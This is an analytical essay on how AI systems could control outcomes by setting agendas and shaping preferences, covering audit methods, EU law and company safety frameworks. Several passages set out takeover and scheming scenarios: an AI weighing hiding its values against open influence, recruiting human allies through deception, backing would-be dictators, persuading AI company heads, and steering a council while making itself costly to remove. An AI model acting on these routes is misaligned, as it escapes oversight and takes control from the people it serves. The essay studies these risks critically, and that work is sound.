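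She compares the expected returns from hiding and from influencing people openly. Suppose hiding gives the system one chance in a thousand of controlling the whole future, which is worth 0.1 per cent of the future on average. If open influence gives it an even chance of controlling 1 per cent, that is worth 0.5 per cent, or five times as much. The comparison assumes that the system values a share of the future in proportion to its size. A system that cared only about controlling all of it would still prefer to hide.

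Grace notes that a system openly promoting strange values would be much more visible than one lying in wait, but her calculation leaves out that its developers could then see those values and train them away. The system's influence also might not last, since most of the effect of a single conversation in the persuasion experiments faded within months. A taste for stripes might last longer than an opinion because nobody minds stripes. For the same reason, spreading that taste would not count as the third dimension of power, which requires that people would otherwise have objected, so the system would have some control over what the world looks like without dominating anybody.

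Grace does not think this would clearly be bad, at least if the change came gradually and people enjoyed the new symbols. One reader replied that much depends on what the system values. A few stripes would satisfy some systems, but another might want people to spend all their time making them.

### What depends on the answer

Residents who wanted traffic lights but got roundabouts have lost control over their streets, no matter who or what was responsible. They still need to know the cause, because a remedy that works for one cause may do nothing about another.

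If the company tuned its model to favour roundabouts because it had invested in them, a court could hold the company liable and order it to stop. If the system pursued roundabouts against its instructions, new instructions would not help, so the company would have to retrain it or councils would have to stop using it for this work. If a dozen models learned the same preference from the same published plans, correcting one of them would change little, so councils might need to commission some plans from people who had not seen a model's draft.

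Competitive drift is even harder to remedy, because no firm or country can safely hold back alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since the more expensive a limit is to follow, the more people gain by evading it. They also think the limits would need international coordination to work.

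An impersonal explanation can also protect people who exploit the system. *AI as Social Technology* describes how grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The grades helped honest traders but also let grain elevator owners mix in just enough good wheat to sell poor wheat at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how a technical-looking scheme was rigged against them. People who suspect that an AI system is working against them may have the same trouble.

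In *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu distinguishes three levels of AI power. AI can displace people's everyday decisions, alter the direction in which a society develops, or threaten humanity's existence. Liu maps these levels roughly onto Lukes's view, but the match is loose because the levels differ mainly in how much is at stake, while Lukes's dimensions differ in how power works. Liu also argues, more relevantly here, that AI weakens the means by which people check power, partly by making them feel inferior to AI. For example, a council that assumes the model's judgment about streets is better than its own may never ask whose preference it is following.

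The answer can also change while the system stays the same. While nobody knows that a model favours roundabouts, its maker may have no more to do with the result than the sign manufacturer does. Once a researcher measures the preference and tells the maker, leaving it in place becomes a choice, and on Lukes's view a failure to act can be an exercise of power.

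## Detecting and limiting control over agendas and preferences

The usual records of an AI system's performance would not reveal that it had led hundreds of councils to build roundabouts. A win rate covers only the contests that took place, and a benchmark score measures how well a system does tasks that somebody else chose. Many organizations also log how often human reviewers overrule a system, which shows when they wanted something else, but reviewers can only choose among the options they know about.

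Suppose an AI system prepares 100 decisions for the factory town's council. In every case the system favours option A, but the councillors would pick option B if they saw it. If the system leaves B out 90 times, the councillors overrule it in the ten cases where B appears, so the logged overrule rate is 10 per cent. If it leaves B out every time, the rate falls to zero. The rate would also be zero if the system always proposed what the councillors wanted, or if it had taught them to prefer A.

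### Measurements that could reveal hidden control

An auditor can compare the options a system shows with the options that exist. Suppose there are twelve ways to deal with soot from a factory, three of which would cost the factory money, and an assistant lists four. Any list of four leaves out eight, so the number of omissions proves little. An assistant that picked four at random would miss all three costly options about a quarter of the time. If ten independent answers all missed them, chance would be a poor explanation, because random picks would produce that result only about once in a million tries.

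The assistant might still have left out lawsuits for an innocent reason, such as that they rarely help people with sooty windowsills. The auditor therefore has to judge how useful each option is, or change the assistant's instructions and see whether its list changes. This method misses options that nobody has written down and options that disappeared years ago. If local lawyers have stopped taking soot cases, a lawsuit will not be on the auditor's list either.

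Researchers can also withhold a system from a random group and compare them with people who keep using it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites one such study, from before the 2018 US election. People who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. The 2020 experiments, which only changed what people saw in their feeds, found no significant change in polarization. Removing a system may therefore reveal effects that adjusting it does not.

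This comparison goes wrong when a system also affects people who do not use it. Suppose an assistant that never mentions the complaints line lowers the share of its users who complain from 20 to 10 per cent. Other residents notice that their neighbours are complaining less, and the share who complain among them falls to 14 per cent. Researchers comparing the two groups would find a difference of 4 points, although the assistant lowered the share among its users by 10. They could avoid this by withholding the assistant from whole towns, but they would need many towns. The method also shows only that a system has an effect, not that anyone intended it. To test for control, researchers would have to vary the system's aim, as Salvi and colleagues did by choosing the sponsored books at random.

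To detect changes in what people want, researchers need a record of what they wanted before. Google DeepMind (2026) used a short version of this method in its manipulation trial. In a longer study, researchers could ask residents to write down what they want for their town and which changes of mind they would welcome. A year later, researchers could ask again and then show them their earlier answers.

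A participant's wants might have changed anyway, so the study would need a comparison group. The first interview could also affect her. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form preferences while answering, and that the wording matters. For instance, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than how many die, even though the odds are the same. Researchers could skip the first interview for half the participants and check whether the later answers differ. But the first interview can't recover what she wanted before an earlier influence changed her.

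Issues that people raised but nobody decided may leave records. A researcher could count the letters, petitions and calls on each subject and compare them with the council's agenda. If 300 letters about smoke led to no agenda item and 20 about parking led to five, the smoke letters deserve a closer look. AI systems make this much less work, since one can read decades of letters and group complaints that city departments filed separately. The method misses people who never complained, whether from fear, resignation or contentment. It also doesn't distinguish suppression from a reasonable choice to deal with something else, a problem that was part of the dispute over nondecisions in the 1970s. The method requires that somebody keep the original letters, not just an AI system's summary of them.

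### The AI Power Disparity Index

Measurements like these cover one system or one town at a time. In 2025, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed a way to track power across the whole AI industry and the people it affects. They start with four groups: technology companies, governments, academia and civil society. For each pair, the index would record six things about A's power over B:

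- the resources A has, such as data or money
- the means by which A uses them
- the aspects of B's behaviour that A can affect
- how far A can change the probability of each response
- what it costs A to exert influence
- what it costs B to comply or refuse

Most of this comes from Dahl, and the fourth item is his *M*. Kim and colleagues mention Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes, only as possible additions. Even so, the index could record some of Lukes's third dimension of power, because Kim and colleagues include beliefs and emotions in the behaviour that A can affect, and one of their examples is a social media company that changes a person's political beliefs. The cost of refusing could also reflect some of the landlord's power over tenants who have stopped suing.

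The second dimension fits less well. Kim and colleagues suggest counting press releases as an indicator of influence over the political agenda, but concede that the count does not fully capture this influence. A company that keeps an issue quiet may publish no press releases. The index also covers only human groups, so it would not show whether an AI system had power of its own.

So far it has been designed but has not produced any scores. Kim and colleagues want experts from all four groups to choose the indicators through the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary after each. Anonymity should make it harder for prestigious participants to dominate, and an open first round would let people raise subjects the organizers had not thought of. Both are sensible protections against agenda control within the project. But a panel cannot estimate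 how much a company changes people's beliefs unless someone has run an experiment that measures it.

### Four safeguards and their costs

Institutions limited agenda setters long before AI, and some of their methods should work on AI systems too. One is to let residents add items by petition. If 50 signatures force a council vote on smoke pollution, neither the chairman nor a program that sorts the council's mail can keep the issue off the agenda. But the council has limited time. If it sets aside 40 hours a year for petitions and each takes half an hour, it can hear 80. If residents use AI to write 800 petitions and collect signatures for them, somebody has to choose which 80 to hear, and that person becomes a new agenda setter. Requiring more signatures would reduce the number of petitions, but it would also shut out small groups, and no signature threshold helps people who are afraid to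 sign.

A council can also take proposals from several sources, which would end the kind of monopoly the official had in the budget example. Councillors would have to pay for the extra drafts and read them. Where majority preferences form a cycle, as in the four-policy example, more proposals do not lead to a stable choice, and whoever decides when to stop has great influence over the result. Two drafts offer less choice than they seem to if they come from the same AI model or from models with the same bias.

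The power to reopen decisions helps when people discover too late that a draft left something out. It also reduces the incentive to hide an option, because the decision may not last once the option comes to light. But it creates uncertainty, so a factory owner will hesitate to buy expensive filters if the council might repeal the ordinance next year. If only the agenda setter can reopen decisions, she gains extra rounds in which to move the group towards what she wants, although the theorem on deadlines implies that she may do worse if the rounds never end. Laws that expire automatically strengthen the official who drafts the renewal, because the alternative to her draft is no law.

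Rival assistants protect people in much the same way as rival proposals do. Suppose each of two assistants leaves out the complaints line 30 per cent of the time. If their omissions are independent, both will leave it out only 9 per cent of the time. But if both learned the habit from the same texts, they may leave it out in the same cases, and the figure would stay at 30 per cent. Asking twice also takes time and gives a person's private details to two companies. Rivals may also make flattery worse, since someone with a bad restaurant plan can keep trying assistants until one praises it.

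### European rules

The European Union regulates some of this influence directly. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, or with that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group.

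The ban thus includes Dahl's comparison with what B would otherwise have done, and adds a requirement of harm that Lukes eventually dropped from his definition of power. A chatbot that covertly steers readers to a sponsored book costing a few dollars may well change their decisions, but the harm would be hard to call significant. Because the Act also mentions groups, a regulator could argue that small losses to millions of people add up to significant harm. Omissions are also difficult, since a regulator would have to show that an incomplete list was a deceptive technique and not just a short answer.

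The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The rule lets people leave a feed that adapts to their individual weaknesses. But the version without profiling does not have to be the default, so the rule does little for users who never open the settings. It also does not stop a platform from promoting the same posts to everybody, which requires no profiling.

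The Oxford Internet Institute points out that both laws cover matters such as harmful content, discrimination and threats to democratic processes, but do not directly address how AI can shape opinion by drafting, editing or explaining posts. The duty to offer a feed without profiling wouldn't help, because a chronological feed would still contain the posts that AI had rewritten. The AI Act's harm threshold also fits this kind of influence poorly, because a slightly more emphatic post about gun control harms no identifiable person, and the post's author may have approved every word.

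### What AI companies promise

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection, but they treat persuasion differently. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks that September. The current threshold is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was published in April and was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in late July. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm.

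Google DeepMind calls this threshold "exploratory" and expects it may change a lot. The company also tracks a lower level of risk for chemical, biological and similar weapons, but not for manipulation. If a model reached the threshold, the company would apply safeguards against misuse and document its case that the model was safe enough to release. The framework recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation does damage more slowly than some other threats and because society can defend itself.

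The threshold covers misuse by "threat actors". Google DeepMind also considers misuse by insiders and judges that background checks and access limits are enough. Neither covers a company that openly decides to steer its own users, or a model that steers people without anyone intending it to. Other parts of the framework cover models that might escape human control, but their thresholds concern stealth and AI research, not persuasion.

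OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, dropped persuasion as a category. The first version, from December 2023, had included it. Its highest level, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The 2025 version tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

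OpenAI does not explain which of these tests persuasion fails. A slow change in what people want might fail several of them, because it is hard to measure, nobody feels it immediately, and the people it has changed may report no harm. The decision is easier to defend for single conversations, whose effects mostly fade. But OpenAI keeps a list of research categories for risks that don't yet meet the tests, and it did not put persuasion there either. Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion calls for a society-wide response, but thinks this does not excuse the company. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

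OpenAI says it handles persuasion through rules against political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, through investigations of misuse, and through its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. An earlier version of the Model Spec told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 revision makes human agency one of five central values and asks models to help people make their own decisions. This guidance covers everyday steering that would never reach Google DeepMind's threshold, but OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

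The framework is also changing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August. The events that prompted it involved hacking, not persuasion. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging its new model by the existing framework.

### Setting limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran propose to make people's changing preferences part of what an AI system must take into account. In their model, a system's actions affect the world, what a person believes about it and what the person wants. So does the interface, which designers control. Wants come in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to general values. The system should improve people's lives as far as it can, subject to five limits:

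- It should not set a person's layers of wants against each other, for example by helping a father earn more for his family in a way that leaves him no time for them.
- The person should endorse the result at the end.
- The system should move wants only so far.
- It should not make people more mistaken about facts that affect what they want.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

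The limit on how far wants may move has a simple mathematical form. Let Δ<sub>t</sub> be the distance at time *t* between the wants a person would be expected to have with the system and those expected under some baseline. Then

Σ<sub>t</sub> Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ *B* and Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ *δ* at every *t*

where *B* is a total budget for influence and *δ* is the largest gap allowed at any time.

Suppose a man's liking for reality shows would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale without a recommendation program, and the budget *B* is 60. A program that raises it to 22 and keeps it there uses 2 points of the budget each week and exhausts it after 30 weeks. Another program could raise it to 50 for two weeks, let it fall back, and use the same amount. The rule therefore treats a small lasting change like a large brief one, and over a long enough period it would forbid a program from creating even a slight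 permanent taste for the piano. Kanwal and Tran intend *δ* to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the distance from the baseline. If *δ* is 30, the program may raise the man's liking from 20 to 50 in a week.

These details could be fixed, but someone would still have to choose the baseline and the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a tutoring system with a human tutor, and other systems perhaps with minimal intervention. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly for a person whose wants come from addiction or prejudice, because it would protect those wants. They also acknowledge that their five limits are not the only reasonable ones, and that no formula determines which changes count as improvements.

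A company that made these choices for a billion people would itself have considerable power of the third dimension. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models follow instructions instead of their own view of what is good for society. Training them to do otherwise, it says, would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality". But a company cannot avoid the problem by declining to choose, because a system people use every day may change what they want anyway. Kanwal and Tran therefore want the choices stated openly, with stricter requirements for systems that have more influence.

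Users could make some of these choices themselves. A user might let her assistant encourage an interest in opera but not change her politics, although the limits she sets may reflect earlier influence. The rule about facts requires less judgment to apply, since an outsider can test whether an assistant's users have become more mistaken.

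## The argument that these powers matter more than winning

Audits, petitions and second drafts cost time and money, so it matters how much control they would guard against. One argument holds that a highly capable AI system could control more by setting agendas and shaping what people want than by beating every opponent. It has five premises:

1. Many things happen without any contest over them.
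2. A contest can only produce a result that its options and rules allow.
3. People who no longer want something do not fight for it.
4. A highly capable AI system could head off contests, decide the options and change what people want.
5. Doing so would give it more control over outcomes than winning contests would.

The argument's assumptions about contests, rules and preferences would hold without computers, and the evidence for them is good, with some qualifications. It is less certain what an AI system could do. The claim that these powers matter more than winning is the hardest part to defend, because it depends on how many issues people contest and who chooses them.

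### What happens without a fight

Even bitter disputes can end peacefully, because both sides lose something by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that, under very broad conditions, there is a settlement that both countries in a dispute would prefer to war. Suppose two countries disagree about a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fought, country A would have a 70 per cent chance of taking all of it, and each side would suffer losses of 10. A can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, and B can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than war.

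If A's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, the range moves up to between 80 and 100. The two countries may never fight, but A now gets more because it would probably win if they did. The landlord whose tenants have stopped suing benefits in the same way. So the ability to win still matters, even though many things happen without a contest.

Fearon also explains that rational leaders sometimes fight anyway because they hide how strong or determined they are in the hope of a better deal, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. An AI system with a long record of victories should therefore face fewer challenges than an equally capable one that nobody has tested.

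Rules can matter more than skill once a contest begins. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules, considers a committee that can act only if everyone agrees. Suppose it has five members, each equally likely to vote yes or no. A member who wants a proposal to pass will succeed one time in 16, when the other four also vote yes. A member who wants to stop it has the same vote but will always succeed, because the proposal fails by default.

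People can also break rules. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, imagines a US Senate majority leader who wants to make it easier to end debate on changes to the Senate's rules. The existing rules require two-thirds of those voting to end such a debate. The leader announces that a new Senate is not bound by the old one's rules, and a simple majority backs him at each step, so the Senate does something its own rules forbade. Habits of thought may be harder to break than written rules. Riker's *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, about the design of the American presidency in 1787, counts culture and ideology among the limits on possible outcomes.

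Changing what people believe and want can remove opposition, sometimes indirectly. Lukes and Haglund cite Thomas Frank's account of politics in Kansas, where Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers. Farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed each year, and the very rich gained by far the most from repeal. Lukes and Haglund see this as powerful people encouraging others to hold beliefs that serve the powerful. They also describe white miners in the American South whose racism kept them from joining black workers against the mining companies. These miners were on strike and had not given up their demands, but the companies benefited because the miners did not want the allies they needed.

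However, changing some people's minds may achieve nothing. If 50 signatures force the factory town's council to vote on smoke and 200 residents want filters, a campaign that persuades half of them to drop the idea still leaves twice as many as the petition needs. To prevent the vote, it would have to persuade at least 151.

### Ten issues

Suppose ten equally important issues could come before a council this year. If nobody contests an issue, its default takes effect. An AI system favours the default on five of the ten.

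If the system wins every contest but has no influence over which issues people contest, its success depends on how often they do so. Suppose they contest *k* issues at random. The system gets all *k* of these, and on average half of the defaults on the others suit it, so its total is

*k* + (10 − *k*)/2 = 5 + *k*/2

A second system favours the same outcomes and wins only half its contests, but it decides which contests take place. It protects the five favourable defaults and allows contests only on the other five issues. It wins 2.5 of those on average, so it gets the outcome it favours on an average of 7.5 of the ten issues.

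| Issues people would contest at random | Wins every contest | Wins half, but chooses the contests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

The perfect winner therefore does better only when people contest more than five issues. It does worse if its opponents choose the contests and allow them only on the five issues where the default already suits it. It then wins all five contests and ends up with the same five issues it would have had if nobody had contested anything, although a weaker system might have lost some of them.

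The break-even point depends on how good the second system is. If it wins a share *q* of its contests, it gets 5 + 5*q* issues, so the perfect winner is ahead only when

*k* > 10*q*

In other words, the share of issues that people contest has to exceed the other system's win rate. The number of favourable defaults does not affect this comparison, because both systems can gain only on issues where the default is against them.

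The example leaves out the resources that contests use and any effect of one result on the next. It also assumes that the second system can stop people from raising the five issues it wants left alone, which may be its hardest task.

Random contests are unrealistic too, since people tend to fight over what matters most to them. Suppose two of the issues with unfavourable defaults are worth 10 points each, the other eight issues are worth 1 point each, and people contest only the two big ones. The perfect winner gets both, plus its five favourable defaults, for 25 points out of 28. The system that chooses the contests still averages half of the 23 points on the unfavourable issues, which with its five favourable defaults gives it 16.5. Perfect winning is now much better than choosing the contests, even though people contested only two issues.

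The example shows that control over the agenda can be worth more than winning every contest, but not that it usually is. Which is worth more in a real town depends on what people fight about there.

Some litigants can nearly choose which cases they fight. Galanter (1974), in *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead*, compares "repeat players", such as insurance companies, with people who go to court once, such as someone hurt in a car accident. A ruling can affect later cases, so a repeat player can settle a case that might produce a bad rule and fight one that is likely to produce a good rule. The accident victim cares about the money and has little reason to care about the rule. Galanter suggests that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up.

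The essay is openly speculative, but it cites Scigliano's 1971 figures on the US government's use of the Supreme Court. The government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. It won about 70 per cent of its appeals, but appellants in general won about two-thirds, so its selectivity hardly shows in its win rate. If choosing cases carefully helped the government, it may have done so mainly through the rules that the Court laid down.

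### Where control of the agenda comes from

A system that chooses which contests take place must first get that position from somebody. *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (Riker, 1980) describes institutions as "congealed tastes". If any policy can be replaced by another that a majority prefers, so can the rules for choosing policies. *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011), a blog post about the Egyptian uprising, quotes Riker as saying that people who keep losing under one set of rules will try to change the rules, and often succeed.

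Even so, neither kind of power always comes first. Someone may gain control of the agenda by winning an earlier contest over the rules, but whoever controlled the agenda then decided whether that contest took place, and one can ask where their control came from. People also hand over control of an agenda without any contest. The factory town's council might let an AI system draft its plans because the system is quicker than the clerk, without anyone thinking of this as a decision about power.

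Even when people do fight over rules, a single change can last for generations, which is effectively permanent for an agenda setter. In 1806 the Senate tidied up its rules and removed the procedure that let a simple majority end debate. Shepsle thinks this may have been an accident. For the next 111 years, a single senator could keep a debate going. The Senate changed this in 1917, after a few members caused a public outcry by blocking a plan to arm merchant ships against the German navy. Riker himself expected rules to change more slowly than policies.

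Riker's losers also have to know that they are losing. According to the post on Egypt, people will replace a government once it becomes evident that the government does not give them what they want or need. A council that never learns what its drafting system leaves out has no reason to change how it gets its drafts. If residents have come to like the results, they will not regard themselves as losers. Riker's mechanism therefore works well against open control of the agenda but badly against control that nobody notices. Hidden control can still end abruptly, because a system that depends on the council's ignorance may lose its position soon after somebody publishes an audit.

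### Control without force

People who discover that an AI system is steering them can ignore its drafts or turn it off, unless somebody can stop them. Lukes and Haglund give two examples of the coercion that often backs control of an agenda. US law only weakly protects workers who try to form a union, so employers can discourage unionizing by firing some of them. President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s.

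Fearon's reasoning helps show how far a system without force can still steer. Suppose the town's council could certainly remove its drafting system, but doing so would cause 10 units of harm through delays and lost records. If the system's steering causes 8 units of harm, the councillors are better off tolerating it, even if they know exactly what it is doing. If the steering causes 12, they should remove it. The harm from removing the system therefore limits how far it can steer.

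That limit can rise without anyone giving the system more authority. If the town later uses the same system for payroll, inspections and letters, removing it might cost 30. The system could then steer the town almost three times as far before removing it became worthwhile, though it would still lose any open conflict. This calculation assumes that people resist only when they expect to gain more than they lose. The civil rights protesters who sat in at segregated businesses did not calculate that way, and a town that felt insulted might not either.

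### Steering in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that superior intelligence would give AI systems much less of an advantage in long-range strategy than in engineering. They compare strategy to weather forecasting, where a complex model beats a simple rule of thumb for a few days but gradually loses its lead as the forecast reaches further ahead. They argue that a company run by an AI chief executive would face the same problem, so they expect people to get more from an AI engineer than from an AI executive.

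As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, although the executives earned about three times as much. If information processing were the key to running a company, they argue, companies would choose leaders from the very top of the scale. But the scores show only whom companies hired. They also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

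Barak and Edelman also expected long tasks to be hard to learn. An AI system that gets its reward only at the end may rarely earn it. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the system gets through ten steps about 35 per cent of the time, but a hundred steps only about once in 38,000 tries. AI systems' success with day-long software tasks suggests that this obstacle is smaller than Barak and Edelman thought, at least in work that a computer can check. They would still call such tasks short-term, because someone can judge the program as soon as it is finished. It is much harder to grade a strategy that takes ten years to pay off.

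Controlling an agenda does not require a ten-year forecast, though. The setter in the four-policy example needs to know the current default and how people will vote, but she does not have to plan for the next round until it comes.

The same is true of steering opinion in small steps. Suppose support for a policy moves up or down by one point at random each week. After 100 weeks it will typically be about 10 points from where it began, and no amount of intelligence could have predicted the direction. But an actor that can see the current level and move it by one point a week could keep it very close to a target. Barak and Edelman are right that elaborate plans break down, but constant small corrections can still work. They require the actor to stay in position throughout and to see the effects of its actions. Shaping people's tastes over decades would be much harder, because the effects come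 slowly and tastes have many other causes.

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about social manipulation. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments that AI was more persuasive than expert humans, which is evidence against this view. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results definitive. AI can persuade people discussing a policy by filling the conversation with claims, which would not work on a dog.

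There may still be diminishing returns, since the AI's lead over coached debaters was modest and most of its effect faded. The premise that a capable system could change what people want also goes well beyond the evidence, which is mostly about opinions. There is better evidence that AI can control people's options, since assistants already choose what to show them.

### Rivals

An AI system that tries to steer people may have to compete with others. Barak and Edelman think AI systems with long-term goals should be compared with humans who have AI tools of their own, rather than with unaided humans. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that if several advanced systems compete, people could ally with some of them against others. An AI system that used force would then take a serious risk, so it might prefer to trade. But Bales adds that trade and social manipulation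 can be ways to exercise power over people too.

Rivals cancel each other out best when they push the same people in opposite directions. If one chatbot moves voters 10 points towards a clean-air law and another moves the same voters 10 points away from it, support for the law doesn't change. But if the two chatbots talk to different voters, the two groups may move in opposite directions, even though average support stays the same.

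Rivals may also agree about the agenda while disagreeing about everything else. Two companies whose assistants compete for users could both prefer that the council never discuss a tax on assistants. Each could leave the subject out of its drafts without consulting the other. Competition between them would then protect people on most questions but not on that one.

### Winning a war or finding a friend

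Two essays disagree about how much AI systems would need to fight to take power. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI systems could win an open conflict with humanity if they worked together to do so. By "defeat" he means that people could end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation.

Karnofsky discusses superhuman intelligence, but his own argument rests on the number of AI copies. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI system that can do anything a person can do remotely. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. They would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and could earn money to pay for more copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*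 finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on so many copies. It also questions whether that many new workers would be useful outside a few kinds of work.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that a balance of power among many AI systems would keep people safe. He argues that if the systems shared goals that people did not, and coordinated, they would all be on one side and people on the other. But this argument requires the systems to coordinate as well as share goals. Two assistants that compete for users may share the goal of keeping a tax off the agenda without being willing to fight a war together.

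Influence is important even in this scenario. People could attack or switch off the computers, so the AI systems would first need property where they could operate safely. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent it for them, using deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. Most of the AI systems would behave well until they had a real chance of winning. For a long time, their success would depend on what people believed about them and on nobody forcing a decision about them.

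*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives influence a much larger role. The essay begins with a friend's objection that power is something like an efficient market. A computer can be hacked suddenly, but a society notices strange events and pushes back. The essay replies that some people have taken over nations despite this resistance, so an AI system could choose one or more promising people and help them do the same. It presents this as one possible route and says there are probably faster ones.

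The friend could answer that successful dictators were lucky. The essay responds that Lenin also failed for years until a war gave him an opening. An AI system could be just as patient and could support many candidates at once, which would make the scheme less dependent on luck but much harder to hide. Suppose each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of taking power. If the system backs 100 of them and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. But if each attempt also has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the whole scheme, the chance that none of the 100 does so is only about 13 per cent.

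The essay also suggests that the heads of AI companies would be unusually easy to persuade, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are proud of what they have built. This is a guess about a few people, and no experiment has tested it. The point about their position is stronger, because someone who runs an AI company could give a system access to a vast number of users. Persuading that one person might therefore matter more than persuading thousands of voters.

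Which essay is closer to the truth may depend on how much a system still needs people. Bales describes a middle range of ability in which a system has most reason to seek power over humans. A weaker system could not get such power. A much stronger one might not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance, so it would have little reason to control people, although it could still harm them by changing the world. Setting agendas and shaping preferences would matter most to a system in the middle range, which could influence people but would still need them. Karnofsky's AI systems are in that position while they look for someone to rent them a building.

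### How one kind of power feeds another

Winning a dispute can give the winner control over later agendas. Galanter quotes a study of American car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would guide its treatment of other dealers. The spending made no sense for that case alone, but it may have been a cheap way to decide which complaints were worth bringing in future.

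Control over the agenda can also make skill at winning contests more valuable, and the two powers strengthen each other most where people contest few issues. In the ten-issue example, suppose people contest two issues at random. A system that goes from winning half its contests to winning all of them gains one issue, or 2.5 if it also chooses the contests. If people would contest eight issues anyway, the same improvement gains it four issues without control of the agenda and only 2.5 with it.

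Power can also affect whether opponents organize at all. Lukes and Haglund point out that powerful actors may impose costs, shape options and control agendas before anyone can act together. A company may let a strike drag on until the workers' money runs out. Even if the workers win, the expense may discourage the next group from striking, and the company may avoid another strike for several years.

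This makes it difficult to say how much each dimension of power contributed to an outcome. If the car manufacturer wins its case, other dealers stop complaining, and new dealers come to think of its terms as normal, then all three dimensions have contributed. Any division of the credit into percentages would be arbitrary, because without the ruling the other two effects might never have happened.

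### More of what?

The claim that one kind of power gives more control than another also requires a way to measure control. Counting issues works in the example because all ten are equally important by assumption. In a real town, someone would have to decide how many parking disputes are worth one decision about smoke, and people would disagree. If a system also changed what residents cared about, their ranking of the issues would depend on what it had done.

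Bales raises the related difficulty that gains and losses of power can't be added up without a common unit. If an AI system dominates people, its gain in power is their loss. But a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains a new ability without taking power from anyone, and patients gain too. Bales avoids the problem by asking only whether one party's gain has to disempower another.

Even on a fixed list of issues, the amount of control depends on the comparison used to measure it. Take the perfect winner whose opponents contest only the five defaults it likes. If it had favoured the opposite result on all ten issues, it would have liked the other five defaults, and its opponents would have contested those and lost. All ten outcomes would have been the same, which suggests that it controlled none of them. But if it had not cared about any of the issues and had not defended the defaults,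 its opponents could have won the five contests, which suggests that it controlled five outcomes.
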